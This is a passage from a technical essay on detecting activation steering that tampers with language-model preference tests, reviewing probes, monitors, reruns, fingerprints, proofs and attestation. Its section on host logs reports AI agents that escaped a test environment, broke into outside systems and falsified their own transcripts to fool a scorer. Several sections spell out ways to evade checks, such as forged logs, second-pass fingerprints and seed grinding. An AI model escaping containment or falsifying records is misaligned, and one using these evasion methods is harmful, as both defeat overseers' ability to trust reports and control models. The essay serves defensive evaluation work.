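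Comparing layers might work better. Steering that starts at layer 23 leaves earlier layers unchanged, so the evaluator could use a task's activations at layer 20 to predict where the task should fall along the preference vector at layer 24. This prediction would replace μ, and the evaluator would have to allow only for prediction errors instead of all the differences between tasks. Nobody appears to have tried this on preferences either. It would fail if the evaluator could read only one layer, or only layers on the same side of the edit.

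### A probe that caught steering through images

The best available error rates for a monitor of this kind come from an experiment that steered models with images. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) trained decorative borders for photographs. When a model processes a photo with one of these borders, its activations move roughly as they would if someone had added a steering vector. Borders made the models comply with harmful requests, flatter the user or talk like a villain, and they worked on photos and questions outside the training set.

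The team then tested whether a defender who reads activations could notice the tampering. Each probe projected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's residual stream at the last prompt token onto a direction and raised an alarm if the result fell outside the range seen with an untrained border. The team set this range to allow 5% false alarms and tried the probes on 96 new prompts.

| Probe direction | Share of prompts flagged |
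|---|---|
| The direction used to train the border | 91% to 100%, depending on the border |
| Random directions (median of 100) | 6% to 49%, depending on the border |
| Any direction, with a border of random noise | at most 7% |

The last row shows that the alarm responds to the steering, not to just any disturbance of the image. Probes for one persona often flagged borders trained for another because the persona directions overlap. So an evaluator whose vector only roughly matches the tamperer's might still catch a preference edit.

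A probe along the direction that Qwen uses for refusal normally ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 99% of the time. With the compliance border in place, the figure fell to 55%, so the probe, like the model, mostly failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An evaluator could make the same mistake with preferences by reading the preference vector to confirm that the model really likes the task it chose. Steering changes that reading along with the choice, so the two would agree.

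Much of this result should also apply to direct edits of the activations, which matter more to an evaluator who writes the test prompts and so has little reason to worry about doctored images. A border can only approximate the steering vector, and the compliance borders achieved about two thirds of the effect of direct steering. A direct edit adds exactly the chosen vector, so at the edited layer and tokens, a probe for that vector's direction should detect it at least as easily as it detects a border.

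The detection rates may not apply to tampering with preference tests. These borders changed the model's behaviour drastically. The villain border produced misaligned replies 66.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary one. Someone tampering with a preference test could succeed with a much smaller effect. Villainy is also rare in ordinary prompts, so activations probably vary little along that direction, whereas preferences differ from task to task. And Bissenali and colleagues read activations at the last prompt token, where Gemma's choice is already encoded, while a preference edit is likely to be clearest at the words of the task itself.

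Even with the rates from this experiment, most alarms could be false. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts and someone steers 100 of them. A probe that catches 91% of steered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 91 steered prompts and about 495 others. The evaluator couldn't tell which alarms were false, but could notice the total. An untampered test would produce about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22, so 586 would be a strong sign of tampering. This only works if the false positive rate is 5% on these prompts, and the rate may be different if the probe was calibrated on other material.

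Bissenali and colleagues also found that they could undo the steering by holding the activations at their usual average along the trained direction, at every layer, while the model read the prompt and replied. This reduced misaligned replies from 66.6% to 4.9%. Doing the same along an unrelated direction reduced them only to 62.5%.

This suggests a check that might work unusually well for preferences. Erasing the preference vector hardly affects Gemma's usual choices. So if holding the activations fixed along that vector changed a large share of the choices in a preference test, steering would be a good explanation. But the evaluator would need permission to edit the running system's activations, not just read them, and the check needs testing on deliberately steered choices.

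### Monitors for related problems

An evaluator who doesn't suspect a specific steering vector might try tools for detecting abnormal activations in general, but researchers built the closest ones for other purposes.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner that checks whether someone has removed a downloaded model's safety training. It uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and measures how far apart the two groups lie in the model's activations. If they lie close together, the model probably lacks safety training. An extra step compares the direction from one group to the other with the same direction in a trusted version of the model.

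Messenger tested the main step on 14 models, each time setting the cutoffs without the model being tested, and the step classified 10 correctly. In two of the four errors, the model's behaviour matched the scanner's result better than it matched the label. But one model complied with nearly every harmful request even though the gap and direction in its activations were normal, so neither step could detect it. Messenger considers this kind of change undetectable from middle-layer activations alone.

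The scanner checks for changed weights, and Messenger excludes attacks that don't change them. The scanner would be a poor way to detect steering. If someone added the same vector to every prompt's activations, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts would shift by the same amount at the edited layer, so the gap between them there wouldn't change. If the steering ran only on preference questions, it would be off when the scanner ran its harmful and harmless prompts.

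Research on the regions where normal activations lie is closer to what an evaluator wants. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) investigated why models keep writing sensible text after someone disturbs their activations. They compared activations from real text with artificial ones, including some drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Any monitor that uses only the mean and covariance would classify those random activations as normal.

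The model's layers still treated the artificial activations differently from real ones. Real activations usually get somewhat longer as they pass through a block of layers, while the artificial ones grew less or even shrank. At the best layers, ranking activations by this growth alone placed a real one above an artificial one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. The signal faded in later layers as the model gradually moved the artificial activations towards normal regions, so a monitor would have to read activations close to the edited layer.

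Steered activations are harder to spot this way than random numbers. Finlayson and colleagues found that activations fall into separate regions, which they call basins, and that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. When English text is steered towards Chinese, for instance, its activations end up where those of Chinese text normally lie. A steered activation can therefore be in a normal place for some other prompt. The full-strength edit to Gemma's preferences turns an activation by only about 3°, which might not move it out of its original basin. Finlayson and colleagues didn't test whether their measurements could detect tampering, and their results give only modest hope that the measurements would detect a small preference edit.

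### Monitors that developers already run

Anthropic already monitors its models' activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of the company's production monitors, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for building these tools is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

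*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one translation method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

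A description like this could easily miss steering. If someone has made a task more attractive to the model, a description could accurately state that the model finds the task attractive without showing where the attraction came from. The rebuilding step might help more, because the method may do worse on activations unlike those in its training data, and a large rebuilding error would then be a warning. But the method already loses some information on ordinary activations, so a small edit might be hard to distinguish from that normal error.

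The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. People who know how a monitor works can sometimes evade it, so detection rates measured without a determined opponent are probably too high.

A developer's own monitors would be most useful against an intruder, or against an insider who can change the serving code but not the monitors. They offer outsiders little protection against the developer itself. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to check whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would catch a serious problem, and whether they deserve trust. The proposal is about misbehaving AI agents, but the same checks apply to steering. For example,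 a monitor can only protect a preference test if it runs on the server that answers the questions.

### Why steering code proves little

An evaluator who inspects that server may well find code for adding vectors to activations. This would be weak evidence of tampering, because people who examine models now routinely use steering.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI, and to deny them. An AI investigator then tried to work out what each model was hiding. One of its tools had the model answer every question twice, once normally and once with a steering vector added at layer 40 at every token. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. A vector meant to make the model more honest lowered this to 22.3%, although another vector, based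 on the openings of confessions, did better than chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. The best tool, which had a helper model write many different prompts and used no steering, reached 58%.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to audit models. They simulated decisions about criminal trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. To test whether gender affected a decision, they removed the component of the model's activations along a gender direction, added back a chosen amount, and recorded how the decision changed. This often revealed a substantial dependence on gender or another protected attribute where changing the prompt's wording had shown little or none.

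Monitoring and steering can use the same parts of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons in open models could detect harmful text, and that similar neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A company that stores a preference vector to watch for tampering also has the vector it would need to tamper with the model.

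The evaluator therefore needs to know when the code ran, on which requests and with which vector. Evaluators can also test their monitor by steering a trusted copy of the model on some preference questions but not others, then counting how many of each the monitor flags. This would replace the rough calculations above with measured error rates for that model and that test.

### Logs from the host

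An evaluator could answer many of these questions using records of the steering code and the model's activations, if the records were trustworthy. But the host usually produces those records and may be the one tampering.

People investigating AI agents have already found falsified records. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found the agents had looked into ways to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. A host that controls its own server could falsify a log of activations much more easily than these agents could falsify written transcripts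 on a system that belonged to someone else.

The simplest way for a host to forge an activation log is to run the same prompt without steering and submit the log of that run. The activations in it are genuine, so a monitor that looks for abnormal activations can't detect the forgery. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is tampering and runs a monitor with a 5% false positive rate on the host's log. The monitor would flag 5% of logs whether or not they were forged, so a clean result leaves the chance of tampering at 10%. If the evaluator had recorded the activations independently, and the monitor caught 91% of steered runs, a clean result would lower that chance to about 1%.

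The host's logs are more useful when the evaluator suspects someone other than the host, because an intruder who changes the serving code may not be able to change records stored on a separate system. A log that shows steering is strong evidence no matter who supplies it, since a host has little reason to invent it. If the host is the suspect, a log with no sign of steering is evidence against tampering only if the evaluator can show that the logged activations are the ones that produced the model's answer.

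## Rerunning the computation to check it

An evaluator with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun the prompt and compare the result with the host's, without needing the host's logs. This reference run is the most direct test for steering because the evaluator doesn't have to guess the vector, layer or tokens. The same weights and prompt should give nearly the same result, and an edit anywhere in the computation should change it. Results differ slightly between servers even without steering, so the evaluator has to know how much difference is normal.

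### Why honest runs disagree

Computers round the result of each calculation, so (a + b) + c can give a slightly different total from a + (b + c). Graphics processors split long sums in different ways depending on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1 comes out as 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another.

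These errors accumulate over the billions of operations in a language model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely token.

Rounding matters most when a choice is close. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the server's software and chip. In log-odds, that is −0.50, 0.00 or 0.25. These round numbers probably come from a 16-bit number format in which scores between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. Tampering that moves a preference from 50% to 55% adds only 0.2 to the log-odds, and servers that haven't been tampered with can differ by more than that when a choice is close. Answers to most questions probably vary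 less than in this example.

Karvonen and colleagues point to software that gives identical results on the same hardware regardless of how busy the server is. If the host and the evaluator both used it on the same type of chip, the evaluator could check that the results match exactly. Otherwise, the evaluator can at least copy the host's set-up. Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 combinations of serving software and chips, and could distinguish them using only the text of the replies. When the model always chose the most likely token, 113 prompts were enough to identify every component without error. With random sampling, they identified the main serving program about 76% to 80% of the time on average, and the other components less often.

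### Sharing the random numbers

Sampling is a much bigger problem than rounding. If a model picks each of two tasks half the time, an honest server will disagree with the reference run on half the answers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, removes this disagreement by having the host and the evaluator use the same random numbers.

Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

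total = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the token's score from the model, T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and g is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Using that distribution ensures that each token is chosen with the correct probability. A number called the seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so two servers with the same seed add the same g to the same token.

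Suppose "A" scores 3 and "B" scores 2, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives 0.2 for "A" and 1.5 for "B". The totals are 3.2 and 3.5, so an honest server has to answer "B", even though "A" was likelier. If the host answers "A", the evaluator records the difference:

δ = (highest total) − (total of the host's token) = 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3

When the two agree, δ is zero. If the sampling rules exclude the host's token, δ is infinite, and the method replaces it with a fixed maximum.

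The trusted copy can process the prompt and the host's reply in one pass, as it does during prefill, which gives the scores at every position without generating the reply again. Prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation. The evaluator then averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different chips. In their tests, Karvonen and colleagues focused on how well this check worked when it wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest batches.

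The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, mostly on hundreds of thousands of tokens per set-up. Honest servers generally matched the reference on over 98% of tokens. For the largest model, the researchers measured detection as the chance that a batch from an altered server scores higher than one from an honest server, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the altered server used weights compressed to 4 bits, that chance was 0.9993 with batches of 300 tokens and 0.53 with a single token.

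Another of their tests is closer to steering because it changes the stored keys and values. When the server compressed the key-value cache to 8 bits, the figure was 0.92 with 300 tokens and 0.998 with 3,000. These results are a rough guide to steering at best, because compression adds small errors in all directions, while steering pushes in a chosen one.

Without a shared seed, an evaluator can ask the host to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised, and three differed more from the reference. At least two of those three used an older conversation template with older instructions, which probably explains much of the difference.

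Temperature zero is a poor setting for preference tests because the model always gives its more likely answer. It picks the same task whether it would otherwise choose that task 60% or 99% of the time, so many edits wouldn't change the result. The host could also leave the model unsteered at temperature zero and steer it at every other temperature.

### Two hundred choices with and without a seed

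To see how much a shared seed could help a preference test, suppose an evaluator gives a served model 200 different pairs of tasks. In each pair, the trusted copy would pick one kind of task, say summarising, half the time. Steering raises this to 60%.

Without a shared seed, the evaluator sees about 120 choices of summarising where 100 were expected. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so

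z = (120 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 2.8

A gap this large in either direction would happen by chance about once in 200 tests. That is decent evidence if the evaluator checks only one kind of task.

With a shared seed, the evaluator can compare the answers one by one. The model picks summarising when summarising's lead in score plus the difference between the two random numbers is above zero. That difference follows the same logistic curve as the rule for utility scores. Steering increases the lead, which changes only the answers where the sum was slightly below zero. Their share equals the rise in probability, 60% − 50% = 10%, so about 20 answers flip, all towards summarising.

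If the 98% figure applied to these questions, an honest server would produce about 4 mismatches in 200. The chance of 20 or more would be below one in 100 million.

But the figure may not apply to even choices between two letters, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain. Even when Karvonen and colleagues gave the server the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of its tokens matched. On an even choice between two letters, the wrong seed would match only half the time. If an honest server's mismatches also occur mainly where the likeliest tokens have similar probabilities, scaling up their rates in proportion suggests that 2% to 10% of even choices would mismatch. At 10%, an honest server would already produce 20 mismatches.

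The direction of the mismatches would still reveal the steering. Rounding should move about as many answers towards summarising as away from it, whereas steering would leave a surplus of about 20 towards summarising. Even if 10% of answers mismatched without steering, that surplus would be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

This only works if the evaluator uses many different pairs, because rounding can push the same question in the same direction every time. In the World Cup example, two honest servers differed by 18 percentage points, so 200 repeats of that question would produce about 37 mismatches in one direction, nearly twice as many as the steering caused.

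Shared seeds would also help evaluators detect smaller edits. Without a shared seed, an evaluator who knows the untampered rate needs about 780 comparisons to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. With a shared seed, the evaluator could count mismatches in excess of the honest rate, which would take roughly 100 to 350 comparisons if that rate is between 2% and 10%.

The evaluator needs that many because each one-letter answer provides so little evidence. In the example with 200 choices, 90% of the steered answers are the ones an honest server would have given. The other 10% don't look very suspicious individually. At a temperature of 1, δ can't exceed the amount that steering adds to the log-odds, which is 0.4 for a rise from 50% to 60%, and rounding could easily cause a single mismatch of that size.

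Asking the model to explain its choice would give the evaluator more tokens to check. The altered keys and values would still be in the cache, so they could affect the explanation too. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) provides some reason to expect this. The researchers kept the random numbers fixed to find out how a particular text would have differed if someone had steered or otherwise altered the model. Changes aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. The researchers weren't trying to detect tampering, and a preference vector might have fewer side effects, but any side effect in the explanation would add to the evidence.

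### Comparing activations

A small change in a model's scores usually leaves the chosen token the same. The activations still change, so comparing them can reveal an edit with far less text. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, the host sends a compressed fingerprint of its activations with each reply:

f = Pa

Here a is the activation vector at one token, and P is a matrix that projects it onto a few random directions, giving one number for each. The host and the evaluator generate P from a shared seed. The evaluator uses P to calculate the trusted copy's fingerprint and measures its distance from the host's. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so comparing even 8 or 32 numbers can show whether two vectors with thousands of numbers differ.

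With two tokens, this method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly, with a figure of 0.9997. It needed about eight tokens to reach 0.998 for compression of the key-value cache. The method doesn't need a shared sampling seed, but the host has to change its software to record and send the fingerprints.

Fingerprints would avoid the main weakness of steering monitors that compare one task's activations with those of other tasks. The evaluator compares the activations with what the same model computes for exactly the same words, so differences between tasks cancel out and the only ordinary variation left is numerical noise. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the tamperer's vector, because the fingerprints use random directions, which aren't chosen to detect a particular vector.

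The full-strength edit to Gemma is 6% of a typical activation's length. It would probably be noticeable if the fingerprint covered the option's words at a layer above the edit. An edit of about 0.25% of that length might move a preference from 50% to 55%, and it would be harder to detect because a common 16-bit format can round each number by up to 0.4%.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier kind of fingerprint, which records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer and their positions. It uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and Activation-DiFR needs 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. But TOPLOC fingerprints the prompt as well as the reply, which matters in a preference test because the options are in the prompt.

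TOPLOC could detect hidden instructions in the prompt, including an instruction to always praise tacos. This is the closest published test to preference steering, because the instruction changed what the model favoured without changing its weights. However, an extra sentence at the start of the prompt probably changes the activations much more than a small steering vector would, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC struggles with subtle changes.

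Both kinds of fingerprint have a serious gap. They show that an unedited model would produce these activations when reading the text, but not that it generated the text. A host could steer the model, get the answer "A", then run the prompt and the "A" through the unedited model and send the fingerprint from that second run. The check would pass because the fingerprint did come from the unedited model.

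Karvonen and colleagues recognise this gap but think it is little help to a host that wants to save money. Such a host would have to run the full model to produce the fingerprint, which would cancel the savings from running a cheaper one. This reasoning doesn't apply to preference tampering, because the tamperer isn't trying to save money and a second pass over a short prompt takes almost no compute.

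A shared seed closes the gap because the host must then return the answer that the seed produces. But the evaluator must choose the seed. Otherwise, the host could try different seeds on the unedited model until one produced the answer it wanted, and that answer would pass every check without any steering. If the model were equally likely to give either of two answers, finding such a seed would take two attempts on average.

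### What the evaluator needs for a rerun

All of these methods require the weights, so an outsider can use them on Gemma but not on Claude. A developer can use them on its own model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification server on isolated hardware that would recompute replies and score them with the same fixed-seed method. The server is meant to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary replies. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

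A server that reruns the computation could also catch an intruder who steered the model, because Rinberg and colleagues designed it to flag any departure from the expected computation. Like a developer's own monitors, it would do little to guard against the developer unless someone else controlled it. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as METR's team does at Anthropic, might be able to run such a server.

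The evaluator also needs the exact text the model processed, including any hidden instructions and the template around the conversation. Otherwise the reference run will differ from the served model for reasons unrelated to steering, as it did for the Llama services with old templates. If the host discloses its hidden instructions and the rerun then matches, those instructions are enough to explain the answer.

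Recomputing everything a large service produces is impractical, so evaluators of ordinary traffic rely on spot checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes spot checks used in training a reasoning model partly on text generated by contributors' untrusted computers. Validators used TOPLOC to check batches at random. Contributors didn't know in advance which batches would be checked, and they earned rewards for valid batches and incurred penalties for invalid ones.

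Random checks discourage steady cheating, but they can miss tampering that affects only a few runs. If an evaluator checks 5% of runs and the host steers 20 of them, the evaluator has a 36% chance of missing all 20. Preference tests are small enough for the evaluator to replay every run instead. The replay has to cover the runs behind the published results, because a host could behave honestly in an audited test and steer the model in another.

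None of these studies appears to have tested a steering vector. Karvonen and colleagues altered the weights' precision, the cache, the seed, the temperature and the sampling code, and Ong and colleagues tested substituted models, lower precision and hidden instructions. Such a test would be fairly simple to run on Gemma-3-27B. Researchers could steer its choices at various strengths, replay them on different chips, and record how often each method flagged the steered and unsteered runs. They could also measure how often honest servers disagree on close preferences, which would replace the guess of 2% to 10%.

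### Proofs for evaluators without a graphics processor

Cryptographers have methods for checking a computation without repeating it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host convinces the evaluator that a computation gave a certain result while keeping some of the inputs secret. A developer could in principle use one to prove something about Claude's answers without revealing the model's weights.

Systems that can prove a model's computation was run correctly are slow. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. An ordinary reply needs one forward pass for each token, so at that rate a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days to prove.

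*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative that needs much less computation and compared it with zkLLM and TOPLOC on that Llama model. An ordinary run took about ten seconds.

| Method | Extra time for the host | Time to check | Graphics memory for the checker | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
| TOPLOC | 0.14 s | 0.08 s | 71 GB | 83% |
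| TensorCommitments | 0.10 s | 0.01 s | None | 96% |

A one-letter preference test is the easiest kind to check with a zero-knowledge proof, because each answer takes only one forward pass. Proving 200 choices would take about 45 hours. Anthropic's tournament had about 91,000 comparisons, assuming each task faced one opponent per round. Proving all of them at the same speed would take more than two years on one machine. It would probably take even longer for current Claude models, which are probably far larger than Llama 2.

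For a preference test, a proof would certify that a particular set of weights, given a particular prompt, produced the scores used to choose the answer. The proof would fail if someone had added a steering vector to the activations for one option's words. If the proof also covered the sampling step and used a random seed supplied by the evaluator, it would certify the answer itself.

Rerunning the computation wouldn't show that ordinary users get the same weights. A host could retrain the model to prefer summarising and then truthfully prove that the retrained model has that preference. To prevent this, the host could publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which is a short code that fixes them in advance without revealing them. The evaluator would then have to confirm that the host used the same weights for ordinary requests.

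TensorCommitments applies commitments to the activations as well. The host runs the model, commits to all its activations, and only then learns which layers the evaluator wants to inspect. The host reveals selected numbers from those layers, with proofs that they match the commitment. The evaluator recalculates those numbers from their inputs and the weights, allowing for small rounding differences. The evaluator doesn't need a graphics processor but still needs access to the weights, so an outsider couldn't use this method to check Claude.

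Baser and colleagues note that their method doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct. Suppose someone tampers with one layer. The evaluator inspects that layer with probability p and samples k of its numbers. If a share ρ of the numbers is wrong by more than the tolerance, the chance of catching the tampering is at least

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

If a steered option takes up 30 of a prompt's 300 tokens, ρ could be about 0.1. With p = 0.5 and k = 20, the evaluator would catch the edit at least 44% of the time, apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Repeating the check on many choices would soon expose the edit.

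But the check might not count a small edit as an error. If steering changes each number by about 0.25% and the tolerance allows for more than that, ρ is zero and extra samples won't help. Detection also depends on which layers the evaluator inspects. When the evaluator always inspected the same layers and the attacker knew which, every attack on the other layers went undetected. When the evaluator chose layers at random, about 20% of attacks went undetected. These attacks used random noise in the weights and altered prompts, and Baser and colleagues don't appear to have tested steering vectors either.

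### Signed reports from the hardware

Hardware attestation checks the software that runs the model instead of the calculations. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, measure exactly what they have loaded, and sign a report with a secret key built into the chip. Camargo suggests that a report from a model's server could take this form:

R = Sign(H(weights), H(policies), H(sampler), H(code), time)

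H is a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of its input changes. The "policies" are the rules for editing activations, adjusting token scores and filtering replies. A server that loaded a steering vector as one of these policies would have a different hash from a server that didn't.

Attestation has a big advantage for closed models because the evaluator can compare hashes without seeing the weights. If the hashes during a welfare assessment matched those during ordinary use, the evaluator would have good evidence that the developer hadn't set up a special system for the test. The matches are also exact, so rounding doesn't matter, and an edit of 0.25% is as easy to detect as one of 6%.

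But matching hashes don't rule out steering. The code could contain a rule that steers the model only on preference questions, and its hash would be the same during the test and afterwards. Someone has to read the hashed code to confirm that it contains no such rule. The report must also cover everything the code can load while it runs. Software such as *EasySteer* can accept a steering vector after the server has started, and this wouldn't change a hash of the program alone.

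The report Camargo describes also omits the prompt and the reply, so a host could attest one clean server and send the preference questions to another. To prevent this, the protected software would have to sign each answer together with its prompt, so that the evaluator could tell which server had produced the answer.

Camargo's proposal is conceptual, and he reports no experiments. Even a perfect version would require the evaluator to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the code. Such a version would certify that the answer came from the system the host declared, including any declared steering. The evaluator would have to decide whether a preference expressed under that steering should count as the model's own.
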